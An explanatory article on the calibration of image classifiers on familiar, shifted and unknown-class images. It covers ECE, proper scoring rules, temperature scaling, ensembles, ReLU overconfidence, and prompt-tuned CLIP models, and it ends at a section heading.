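# Calibrating vision systems on familiar and unfamiliar images, and designing confidence rewards for both

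## What calibration requires on familiar, shifted and unknown images

An image classifier assigns each image one answer from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or toad, or healthy or diseased. Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on labelled examples. Along with each answer, they output a confidence between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 each, about 80 should be correct.

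A network's confidence matters because other decisions depend on it. In two examples from Guo and colleagues, a car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic network should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. Both safeguards work only if confidence is low on the images the network is likely to misclassify. A system in use also receives images quite unlike its training set, such as a road in fog, a scan from another hospital's machine, or an animal that is not one of its classes.

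### Measuring calibration

A classifier with $K$ possible answers first computes $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier answers with the class whose probability is largest, and that largest probability is its confidence. Write $\hat Y$ for the answer, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat P$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

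$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This condition concerns only the top answer. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, set out two stricter ones. Classwise calibration applies the same test to each class's probability separately, and joint calibration applies it to the whole list of probabilities. Both take many images to check, so researchers mostly check only the top answer.

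Even for the top answer, no test set holds enough images with a confidence of exactly 0.813. The usual way round this is to sort the test images into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. Plotting accuracy against confidence gives a reliability diagram, on which a calibrated classifier follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

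$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ of the $n$ images fall in bin $m$. An imaginary classifier might produce these figures on 1,000 images:

| Confidence bin | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

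Its ECE is 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.076, and since confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the classifier is overconfident throughout. A calibrator, which is any function fitted after training to map a model's raw scores to confidence, can often correct this. The best-known calibrator is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that it does well on images like the held-out ones and much worse on altered ones.

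ECE is popular and intuitive, but its value depends on the number and width of the bins. More seriously, a classifier can get a perfect ECE while ignoring the image. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives an example in which seven of ten images show cats. A model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.

### Proper scoring rules

The Brier score closes that loophole. For a single answer with confidence $c$, let $o$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is $(c-o)^2$, and lower is better. Suppose the true chance of being right is $q$. The expected score is then

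$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, so the expected score is best only when $c=q$. If the true chance is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a confidence of 0.6 and 0.33 for a confidence of 0.9. A score whose expected value is best at the true probability is called a proper scoring rule. The log-loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, is also a proper scoring rule, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

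ECE is not a proper scoring rule. The model that always answers "cat" has a Brier score of 0.21; a model that recognises all ten animals with confidence 1 has a Brier score of 0; and both have an ECE of 0. (For the full list of class probabilities, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all $K$ classes. Some researchers then divide by $K$ and some do not, so published values are not always comparable.)

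Properness can also be understood through decisions. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient, where needless treatment carries a loss of $t$ and a missed disease a loss of $1-t$. The best policy is to treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds $t$. The Brier score is equivalent to the average loss from following this policy, with every value of $t$ from 0 to 1 weighted equally. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that no weighting of the values of $t$ makes ECE rank models in the same order as average loss. They also criticize the Brier score, because equal weighting describes medicine poorly when a missed disease is usually far worse than an unneeded treatment. That criticism is fair, but it concerns which decisions count most, and ECE's problem is more basic.

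Work on unfamiliar images also relies heavily on AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A classifier that assigned 0.99 to every image of a known class and 0.98 to every image of an unknown class would have a perfect AUROC for separating the two, but its confidence on the unknown images would be useless as a probability.

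### The target for each kind of image

A familiar input is an image from the same distribution as the training data. The definition of calibration applies directly to these images, so among those that receive confidence 0.9, nine in ten answers should be right.

For images outside that distribution, Ovadia and colleagues distinguish two cases. A shifted input looks different from the training data, but its correct answer is still among those the system can give. Blur, fog and a new scanner all produce shifted inputs. An unknown-class input shows something for which the system has no correct answer available. Researchers call both "out-of-distribution" (OOD), often without saying which they mean, even though the two cases require different levels of confidence.

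Confidence should still match accuracy on shifted images. If fog reduces a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 60%, its average confidence should fall from 0.92 to 0.60. If accuracy doesn't fall, confidence shouldn't either, even if the images look unusual. A classifier whose confidence dropped to 0.30 on every foggy image would be as badly calibrated as one that stayed at 0.90, and a car using it would discount many correct classifications.

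Every answer offered for an unknown-class image is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence in any of them is 0. Ovadia and colleagues set a looser requirement, checking whether the classifier spreads its probability widely. They don't compute a calibration error for these images because the true label isn't on the list. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) give every unknown-class image an extra label beyond the known classes and measure ECE over the longer list, which helpfully puts all three kinds of image on the same scale.

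Some authors use "calibrated" in a way that blurs these requirements. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, want confidence to be low both on out-of-distribution images and on images that the classifier gets wrong. Calibration does not require the second. If a classifier gets 60 of 100 foggy images right and cannot distinguish those 60 from the rest, the calibrated confidence is 0.60 on all 100, including the 40 mistakes. Separating mistakes from successes is a different skill, though a useful one that a proper scoring rule rewards.

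The target of zero also needs a qualification, because the classifier isn't told which kind of image it has been given. Let $f$ be the probability, given the picture, that it comes from the known classes, and let $a$ be the probability that the top answer is right if it does. The answer is then right with probability $f \times a$. When the picture is plainly of something else, $f$ is near 0 and confidence should be too. But if an unlisted bird looks just like a nighthawk, and nighthawks are on the list, even an ideal observer would give "nighthawk" a substantial probability. Calibration then requires look-alikes to lower confidence in proportion to how common they are.

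Ordinary classifiers fall far short of this. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, trained a classifier on ten kinds of Baltic plankton, using features from DINOv2, a strong pretrained image encoder. They tested it on organisms from outside the ten, along with bubbles and fibres. Mean confidence on these unknown-class images was 0.71, and 28% of them received more than 0.90. The classifier repeatedly assigned particular unknown categories to particular known ones, which in a monitoring programme could falsely suggest a bloom of a known species.

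The problem persists with better features. In a test on bird species, *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) found that a classifier on DINOv2 features accepted 16% of all unknown birds as known species, and 44% of those given a confidence of at least 0.9.

### Why a softmax cannot reach zero

Part of the difficulty is that softmax confidence cannot fall below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, because the probabilities sum to one. The minimum is 0.1 with ten classes and 0.5 with two, so a chest X-ray system that answers "no finding" or "diseased" assigns at least 0.5 to one of them even if the picture is of a bicycle. Temperature scaling cannot lower this minimum, since dividing the logits by a very large number only brings each probability close to $1/K$.

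How much this floor matters depends on the number of classes. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it is 0.001, which is negligible. The plankton classifier had a floor of 0.1 and an average confidence of 0.71, so most of the excess came from what the network had learned. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) notes that unmodified networks of a very common type can reach arbitrarily high confidence far from their training data, and constructs a classifier whose probabilities there are provably close to uniform. A softmax over the known classes can do no better than uniform, which for a two-way medical test still means a confidence of 0.5.

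Designers usually handle unknown-class images in one of two ways. The first is to keep the $K$ outputs and make the uniform distribution the target. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) does this with a training penalty that grows as the output on such images departs from uniform, and describes the uniform output as "zero confidence". The second is to add an output for "none of these", which can take the probability that should not go to the known classes.

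Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a perfectly trained classifier would output under each, assuming that the training data contain unfamiliar images in the right proportion. In the notation above, the confidence in the top known class is

$$\text{uniform target: } f a + \frac{1-f}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{separate output: } f a$$

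Suppose an image has a 0.3 chance of belonging to the known classes, and the top answer has a 0.9 chance of being right if it does. The true chance of a correct answer is then 0.27. With the separate output, confidence in the top class is 0.27 and "none of these" gets 0.70. With the uniform target, confidence in the top class is 0.34 if there are ten classes and 0.62 if there are two. Even after perfect training, the uniform target overstates the chance of being right by $(1-f)/K$, where $f$ is the chance that the image belongs to a known class and $K$ is the number of classes. This confidence may work well enough for flagging unfamiliar images, but it needs correcting before it can be used as a probability, and the correction is larger when there are fewer classes.

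When a system has a separate output for "none of these", that output is the correct answer on an unknown-class image, and a calibrated system may give it a confidence of 0.95. Its confidence in the known classes should still be near zero. A report of "high confidence on unknown images" can therefore describe either a success or a serious failure, depending on which output it refers to.

A model can avoid the floor without an extra class. *SLOVA* (2022) builds on the idea of giving each class its own yes-or-no output, so that all of them can be near zero together. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, can write "0%" as its confidence, though it may not do so on the right pictures.

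### Noise in the image and lack of knowledge

Researchers often distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give the example of a classifier for cows and camels, which should express aleatoric uncertainty about a photograph too blurry to tell which animal it shows and epistemic uncertainty about a photograph of a screwdriver. The example also shows the weakness of the uniform convention, because an output of 0.5 for each animal is correct for the blurry photograph, but both outputs should be 0 for the screwdriver.

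The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clean. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have used the two terms for several different quantities. *Position* (2026) points to experiments in which aleatoric measures detected out-of-distribution inputs better than epistemic ones, contrary to the general belief. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that more data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, as is commonly assumed. Some of it remains after any amount of data of the kind met in use, though one observation of a different kind would remove it.

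### When pooled calibration misleads

A single ECE computed over a mix of familiar, shifted and unknown-class images can hide miscalibration on each kind. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of the three, with accuracies of 0.92, 0.60 and 0, so overall accuracy is 0.507. A classifier that gives every image a confidence of 0.507 has an ECE of about zero on this set, even though it is underconfident on familiar and shifted images and overconfident on unknown ones.

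| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | Error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.92 | 0.507 | 0.41 too low |
| Shifted | 0.60 | 0.507 | 0.09 too low |
| Unknown-class | 0 | 0.507 | 0.51 too high |
| All together | 0.507 | 0.507 | about 0 |

All the images fall in one bin, where confidence matches overall accuracy, so the pooled ECE is about zero. But the confidence is wrong for each of the three groups. A user who relied on it would trust the predictions far too much on unknown-class images and far too little on familiar ones.

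The Brier score does reflect the failure, at 0.250 for the constant confidence and 0.105 for a classifier that assigns 0.92, 0.60 and 0 to the three groups. The difference, 0.145, is the variance of the group accuracies around their mean. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this the grouping loss, the part of a proper score that comes from giving the same confidence to cases with different true probabilities. In their example, a cancer test gives 0.6 to a set of patients of whom 60% have cancer, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another do.

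Pooled calibration also holds only for the mix of images in the test. If unknown-class images made up a tenth of the total instead of a third, with the rest split evenly between familiar and shifted images, overall accuracy would be 0.684 and the constant confidence of 0.507 would be 0.18 too low. Confidences of 0.92, 0.60 and 0 would stay calibrated under any mix. This is probably the best practical argument for checking each kind of image separately, since hardly anyone knows in advance how many unknown objects a camera will capture.

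Constant confidence is an extreme case, but milder ones are common. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes softmax outputs that are calibrated on average but underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on out-of-distribution ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues looked for the effect in 15 pretrained vision models, using 30,000 shifted images that showed ImageNet objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. Most of the models had substantial grouping loss. After recalibration, one model's confidence matched its accuracy overall, but the model was strongly overconfident in one region of its feature space and underconfident in another. They found little or no effect on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a test on familiar images alone would have missed it.

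The same cancelling happens outside vision. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a pooled ECE of 0.073 for a model that was underconfident by 0.05 on one group of questions and overconfident by 0.22 on another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models' stated confidence had a low ECE largely because it clustered near the overall rate of correct answers, 28%. Agreement among repeated answers had a worse ECE, but it separated right answers from wrong ones much better and had the best Brier score.

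Reporting each kind of image separately also shows trade-offs that a pooled average would hide. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) evaluated familiar and shifted images separately on eight tasks, from wildlife cameras to mammograms, using ECE and the Brier score. Methods that improved calibration on shifted images often worsened it on familiar ones, even though the test included no unknown-class images.

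## Why good calibration on familiar images does not carry over

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident after training, and that temperature scaling corrects most of this on familiar images. The method adjusts only one number, which helps explain why it stops working on shifted images.

### How temperature scaling is fitted

Temperature scaling uses a calibration set of held-out labelled images and leaves the classifier's weights fixed. With temperature $T$, the softmax becomes

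$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. Neither changes which logit is largest, so the classifier's answers and accuracy stay the same.

A search then finds the $T$ with the lowest average log-loss on the calibration set. Write $y_i$ for the true class of image $i$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition that the best temperature has to meet:

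$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}(T)\, z_{i,k}$$

The left side is the average logit of the true class. The right side is what that average would be if the classifier's probabilities were correct. For an overconfident classifier, the right side is too large because it puts almost all the probability on the top logit, even when the top answer is wrong. Raising $T$ moves some probability to the lower logits until the two sides are equal. Both sides are averages over the calibration set, so they may still differ on other images.

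If a two-class classifier's top logit is always 4 and its other logit is always 0, its raw confidence is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.98. If it gets 90% of the calibration images right, the condition becomes $4 \times 0.9 = 4p$, so its confidence $p$ should be 0.90. That requires $T = 4/\ln 9$, about 1.8.

Now suppose fog cuts accuracy to 60% but leaves the logits unchanged. The right temperature for the foggy images is $4/\ln 1.5$, about 9.9. With the old temperature, confidence stays at 0.90 and the ECE on foggy images is 0.30.

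### The ratio of wrong to right answers

In this example the best temperature depends on accuracy alone. If the classifier gives $w$ wrong answers for every right one, the best temperature is $4/\ln(1/w)$, which grows as $w$ rises towards 1. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, argue that something similar happens in real networks. They call the ratio of wrong to right answers the difficulty of a dataset. Images that the network classifies correctly usually have a log-loss near 0, and those it gets wrong have a much larger loss, so difficulty strongly affects which temperature minimizes the average loss.

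They tested this on ResNet-152, a large convolutional network, using 25,000 ImageNet photographs as the calibration set. The network's ratio of wrong to correct predictions on this set was 0.27, or about 79% accuracy. They selected images from the set to make easier and harder calibration sets, fitted a calibrator on each, and measured ECE on ordinary ImageNet test photographs. ECE was low when the calibration set's ratio was close to the original 0.27 and rose when it was much lower or higher. The same happened with Spline, a calibrator that fits a flexible curve instead of a single number.

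Shifted images usually have a higher ratio than the calibration set, so a temperature fitted on familiar images leaves confidence on shifted ones too high. Zou and colleagues measured the effect on six test sets with ImageNet's classes. Three were versions of ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs, each with images selected in a different way. The others were artistic renditions, black-and-white sketches, and photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them.

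| Test set | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, top images | 0.043 | 0.017 |
| ImageNet-V2, threshold 0.7 | 0.062 | 0.027 |
| ImageNet-V2, matched frequency | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| Renditions | 0.179 | 0.105 |
| Sketches | 0.246 | 0.158 |
| Photographs chosen to be hard | 0.509 | 0.426 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE on all six sets, but by about three fifths on the first and only about a sixth on the last. Some calibrators can make calibration worse. Zou and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Spline raised ECE from 0.19 to 0.34 on the most heavily corrupted images.

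Fitting the calibrator on harder images can improve calibration on those images but worsen it on easier ones. An existing method, Perturbation, distorts the calibration images before fitting. With Spline on ResNet-152, it cut ECE on sketches from 0.196 to 0.080 but raised it on the top images of ImageNet-V2 from 0.013 to 0.093. Zou and colleagues instead blend a calibrator fitted on easy data with one fitted on hard data.

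Difficulty only partly explains the failure, though. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is another way of describing accuracy, and accuracy can fall without harming calibration. If fog had also reduced the gap between the two logits in the example from 4 to 0.74, the old temperature would have given the correct confidence of 0.60. The failure requires both a drop in accuracy and logits that do not shrink enough to match it. The experiment with selected calibration sets varies accuracy but cannot show much about whether the logits shrink enough, because all its images are familiar. Zou and colleagues call their account of shifted images tentative and note that a change of domain involves many factors besides difficulty.

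For unknown-class images the ratio is infinite, and so is the best temperature, which still leaves confidence at the softmax minimum.

### Corrupted photographs and house numbers

The best-known evidence on shifted images comes from an older study by Ovadia and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tested the networks on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption, including blur, at five intensities each. To test the CIFAR-10 networks on unknown classes, they used photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset.

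They compared an unmodified network with several ways of improving its confidence:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on familiar images.
- Dropout, which switches off random units in the network at test time and averages many predictions.
- An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points.
- Stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over each weight in place of a single value. They could not get this to work well on ImageNet.
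- Cheaper versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer.

The table gives the median ECE over the corrupted versions, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
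| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

All the methods had low expected calibration error (ECE) when images were slightly corrupted. As corruption increased, the ECE of temperature scaling rose steeply, while the calibration of ensembles degraded least. Good calibration on the familiar test set was a poor predictor of which method would do well on the corrupted ones.

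Ensembles probably do better because their members disagree more on unfamiliar images. Suppose three of five networks give "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the other two give it 0.05. Each network is very confident, but the average for "cat" is 0.59. A single temperature cannot produce this effect because it does not depend on whether the networks would disagree about an image. The improvement does not seem to come from size alone, since Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network and saw no improvement in calibration under medium or heavy corruption. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five members, but running five networks takes five times as much computation as running one.

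The results for unknown classes are harder to interpret. On house numbers, temperature scaling gave the most widely spread probabilities of all the methods. But a temperature above 1 spreads the probabilities on every image, including familiar ones, so this result does not show that the network distinguished house numbers from familiar images. In a smaller experiment with networks trained on handwritten digits, most of the methods gave highly confident answers on pictures of letters.

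Ensembles do not solve the problem of unknown classes either. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even with the ensemble, which was the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

Temperature scaling can also do worse than no correction. In an ad-click prediction task, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing some input values. The median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it.

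Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, report results for a more accurate network on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 96.2% on clean images and 69.8% on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling cut ECE by 80% on clean images, from 0.015 to 0.003, but by only 28% on corrupted images, from 0.148 to 0.107. The network's ECE on corrupted images was about ten times its ECE on clean images before scaling, and about 36 times afterward.

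More flexible calibrators did not help much. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, also had an ECE of 0.107 on corrupted images, and Dirichlet calibration, a related method, had 0.114. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Dirichlet calibration did somewhat better than temperature scaling on corrupted images, with an ECE of 0.144 compared with 0.163. These calibrators have many more parameters than temperature scaling, but they fit all of them to familiar images.

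### Confidence far from the training data

Blur and fog change an image by a limited amount. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines how confidence changes as inputs move ever farther from the training data. Its theorem covers ReLU networks, which include many convolutional networks. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise.

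The proof depends on the shape of the function that such a network computes. Its inputs divide into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is

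$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of all the others at a constant rate, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, and it then holds for almost every direction $x$. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition.

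A network with a single number as its input shows the same behaviour. Suppose that class A has training examples between 0 and 1.5, that class B has examples between 2.5 and 4, and that the network has learned the logits

$$z_A = 2\max(0,\,2-x), \qquad z_B = 2\max(0,\,x-2).$$

To the right of $x=2$, the logit of B leads by $2(x-2)$. The confidence in B is then as follows:

| Input $x$ | Lead of B | Confidence, $T=1$ | Confidence, $T=2$ |
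|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.9999999 | 0.9997 |

No training example lies near 10, yet the network is more confident there than at any point in its training data. Training fixed the slope between the two classes, and the line continues at that slope past the last example. A temperature of 2 only doubles the distance from the boundary at which the network reaches a given confidence. No finite temperature stops the network from becoming highly confident far from its training data, and a rule that rejects low-confidence answers doesn't catch these cases because the confidence is high.

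Some classifiers behave differently. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the training data, because their logits shrink with distance.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, usually between 0 and 1, so a valid image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tested how far the idea carries over. They took 10,000 images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values of each until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median multiplier ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. They then clipped the pixel values back to the valid range. Depending on the network, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence.

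Such images are artificial, and confidence on real pictures of unknown things is less extreme. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on familiar test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. On smoothed random noise without scaling, the mean was 0.83. The values for unfamiliar images are far too high, though well below 1. Penalizing confidence on noise during training, as Hein and colleagues propose, lowered some of them considerably.

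The theorem is a good reason not to expect confidence to fall just because an input is strange. It is much less informative about ordinary shifts such as fog, which do not push an image outwards in this way.

### Newer architectures

Much of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 180 models from 16 families. These included vision transformers, which process images with an architecture first designed for language, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor transformers' attention mechanism. The test images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, copies corrupted at five severities, and images from three natural shifts (ImageNet-V2, renditions and hard photographs).

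Calibration error still generally rose with corruption, as Ovadia and colleagues had found, but it rose more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families, with or without temperature scaling. For some recent families, the rise was so slow that Minderer and colleagues think the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice. Model size also had a different effect than Ovadia and colleagues saw. In most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on familiar images, but better calibrated under heavy corruption.

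Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of improving the confidence of one architecture and found that good calibration mostly does not carry over. When Minderer and colleagues compared different architectures, the best models on ImageNet remained the best on the natural shifts. The studies also seem to disagree here because they made different comparisons. Choosing a better model may therefore help on shifted images even when a better calibrator does not.

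It is less clear why the newer models do better. More pretraining data does not seem to be the reason. For one convolutional network, increasing the pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images left ECE on familiar images at 0.0185 after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture. They also found that accuracy and calibration were strongly correlated on shifted images, as one would expect from Zou and colleagues' account. When a model makes fewer mistakes on shifted images, its ratio of wrong to right answers is closer to the ratio on its calibration set, so the temperature it needs has changed less.

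This result has two limitations. First, ECE depends on the binning, and in one model family, changing the number of bins reversed the relation between ECE and accuracy. The best models mostly stayed the same when Minderer and colleagues used the Brier score or the log-loss, so their main comparison is probably sound. Second, the tests covered only shifted images, with none from unknown classes.

Not every transformer is well calibrated under shift. After Zou and colleagues applied Spline to two small vision transformers and ResNet-152, ECE on sketches was 0.160 and 0.208 for the transformers and 0.196 for ResNet-152.

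### Fine-tuned CLIP models

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, classifies images by comparing them with text. One network turns the image into a vector, and another does the same for a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The similarities between the image and the descriptions serve as logits. Users can therefore change the list of classes without retraining the model, which is known as zero-shot classification. Minderer and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was well calibrated for its level of accuracy.

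Users often adapt CLIP to a particular task, and this can harm its calibration. In prompt tuning, a small set of learned vectors replaces the words "a photo of a", and in most versions the rest of the model stays fixed. Training typically uses a few labelled images, often 16 per class, from only some of the classes. Researchers then test the model on those seen classes and on new ones. These new classes differ from unknown classes because their names are on the list at test time, so the model can give the right answer.

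Reliability diagrams in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) show prompt-tuned models that are underconfident on seen classes and overconfident on new ones. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern and describes it as typical. In its tests of nine prompt-tuning methods on CLIP, six had a higher expected calibration error on new classes than on seen ones, and the averages were 0.060 on new classes and 0.045 on seen ones. With SigLIP, a similar model, the averages were 0.043 and 0.028.

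The pattern has exceptions. In tests by Sharifdeen and colleagues, CoOp, an early prompt-tuning method, had an accuracy of 0.35 and an ECE of 0.26 on seen types of aircraft. If all of that error came from underconfidence, CoOp's mean confidence would have to be about 0.10, so overconfidence seems more likely.

The amount of tuning also matters. Ahamed and colleagues tested three standard methods with 4 to 32 images per class. With more images, ECE fell on seen classes but rose on new ones. Two of the three methods that did better on new classes than on seen ones, KgCoOp and ProGrad, keep the learned prompts close to CLIP's original behaviour.

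Temperature scaling fits this situation badly. If a model is underconfident on the seen classes, a temperature fitted on them will be below 1, and it will raise confidence on the new classes too, where confidence is already too high. Sharifdeen and colleagues give average ECE over 11 datasets, with and without temperature scaling:

| Method | Seen classes | Seen, scaled | New classes | New, scaled |
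|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| MaPLe | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.073 |
| KgCoOp | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.052 |

Temperature scaling had the expected effect on MaPLe, which learns prompts for both the image and the text side. It slightly improved calibration on seen classes and worsened it on new ones. CoOp improved on both, which would make sense if it was also overconfident on many of the seen classes. KgCoOp got worse on both. The comparison is rough, because the scaled and unscaled models probably come from separate training runs. They differ in accuracy, which temperature scaling cannot change.

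Changes to training can also improve calibration on seen classes while worsening it on new ones. Ahamed and colleagues tested two additions to MaPLe's loss. One pushes the text vectors of different classes apart, so that the model can be more confident in its top answer. It lowered ECE on seen classes from 0.033 to 0.025 but raised it on new classes from 0.062 to 0.068. The other keeps each class's vector close to the one in the original CLIP. It lowered ECE on new classes to 0.043 and left ECE on seen classes almost unchanged. With both additions, ECE fell to 0.028 on seen classes and 0.041 on new ones, although the first addition alone did better on seen classes.

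Prompt tuning can also improve calibration on unusual images. Ahamed and colleagues also tested MaPLe on several variants of ImageNet with natural shifts. MaPLe's ECE was 0.030 on seen classes, compared with 0.039 for CLIP without tuning, and 0.029 on new classes, compared with 0.040. Accuracy rose by more than eight percentage points in both cases.

Some methods adapt CLIP while it is in use by learning from the unlabelled test images. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, examined four of these methods on the photographs chosen to be hard. To isolate the change in confidence, they looked only at images for which the adapted model gave the same answer as the original CLIP, which made up 61% to 90% of the test set, depending on the method. Accuracy on these images was therefore unchanged, but mean confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points and ECE rose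 by 0.09 to 0.20.

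## How benchmarks separate the cases

The tests in the last section changed different things about the images, which limits the conclusions each result supports. Each test takes a trained classifier with a fixed list of classes and gives it images that differ from its training data in style, content or both. The table compares the best-known of these test sets with an ordinary set of familiar images.

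| Test images | Classifier trained on | What stays the same | What changes | Correct answer on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet | Classes and underlying photographs | Image quality, by a chosen amount | Yes |
| ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet | Classes and, roughly, the way of collecting | The photographs | Yes |
| ImageNet-R and -Sketch | ImageNet | Classes | Style | Yes |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Classes | Difficulty | Yes |
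| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Style and source | Classes | No |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Little besides image size | Classes and style | No |

### Shifted images

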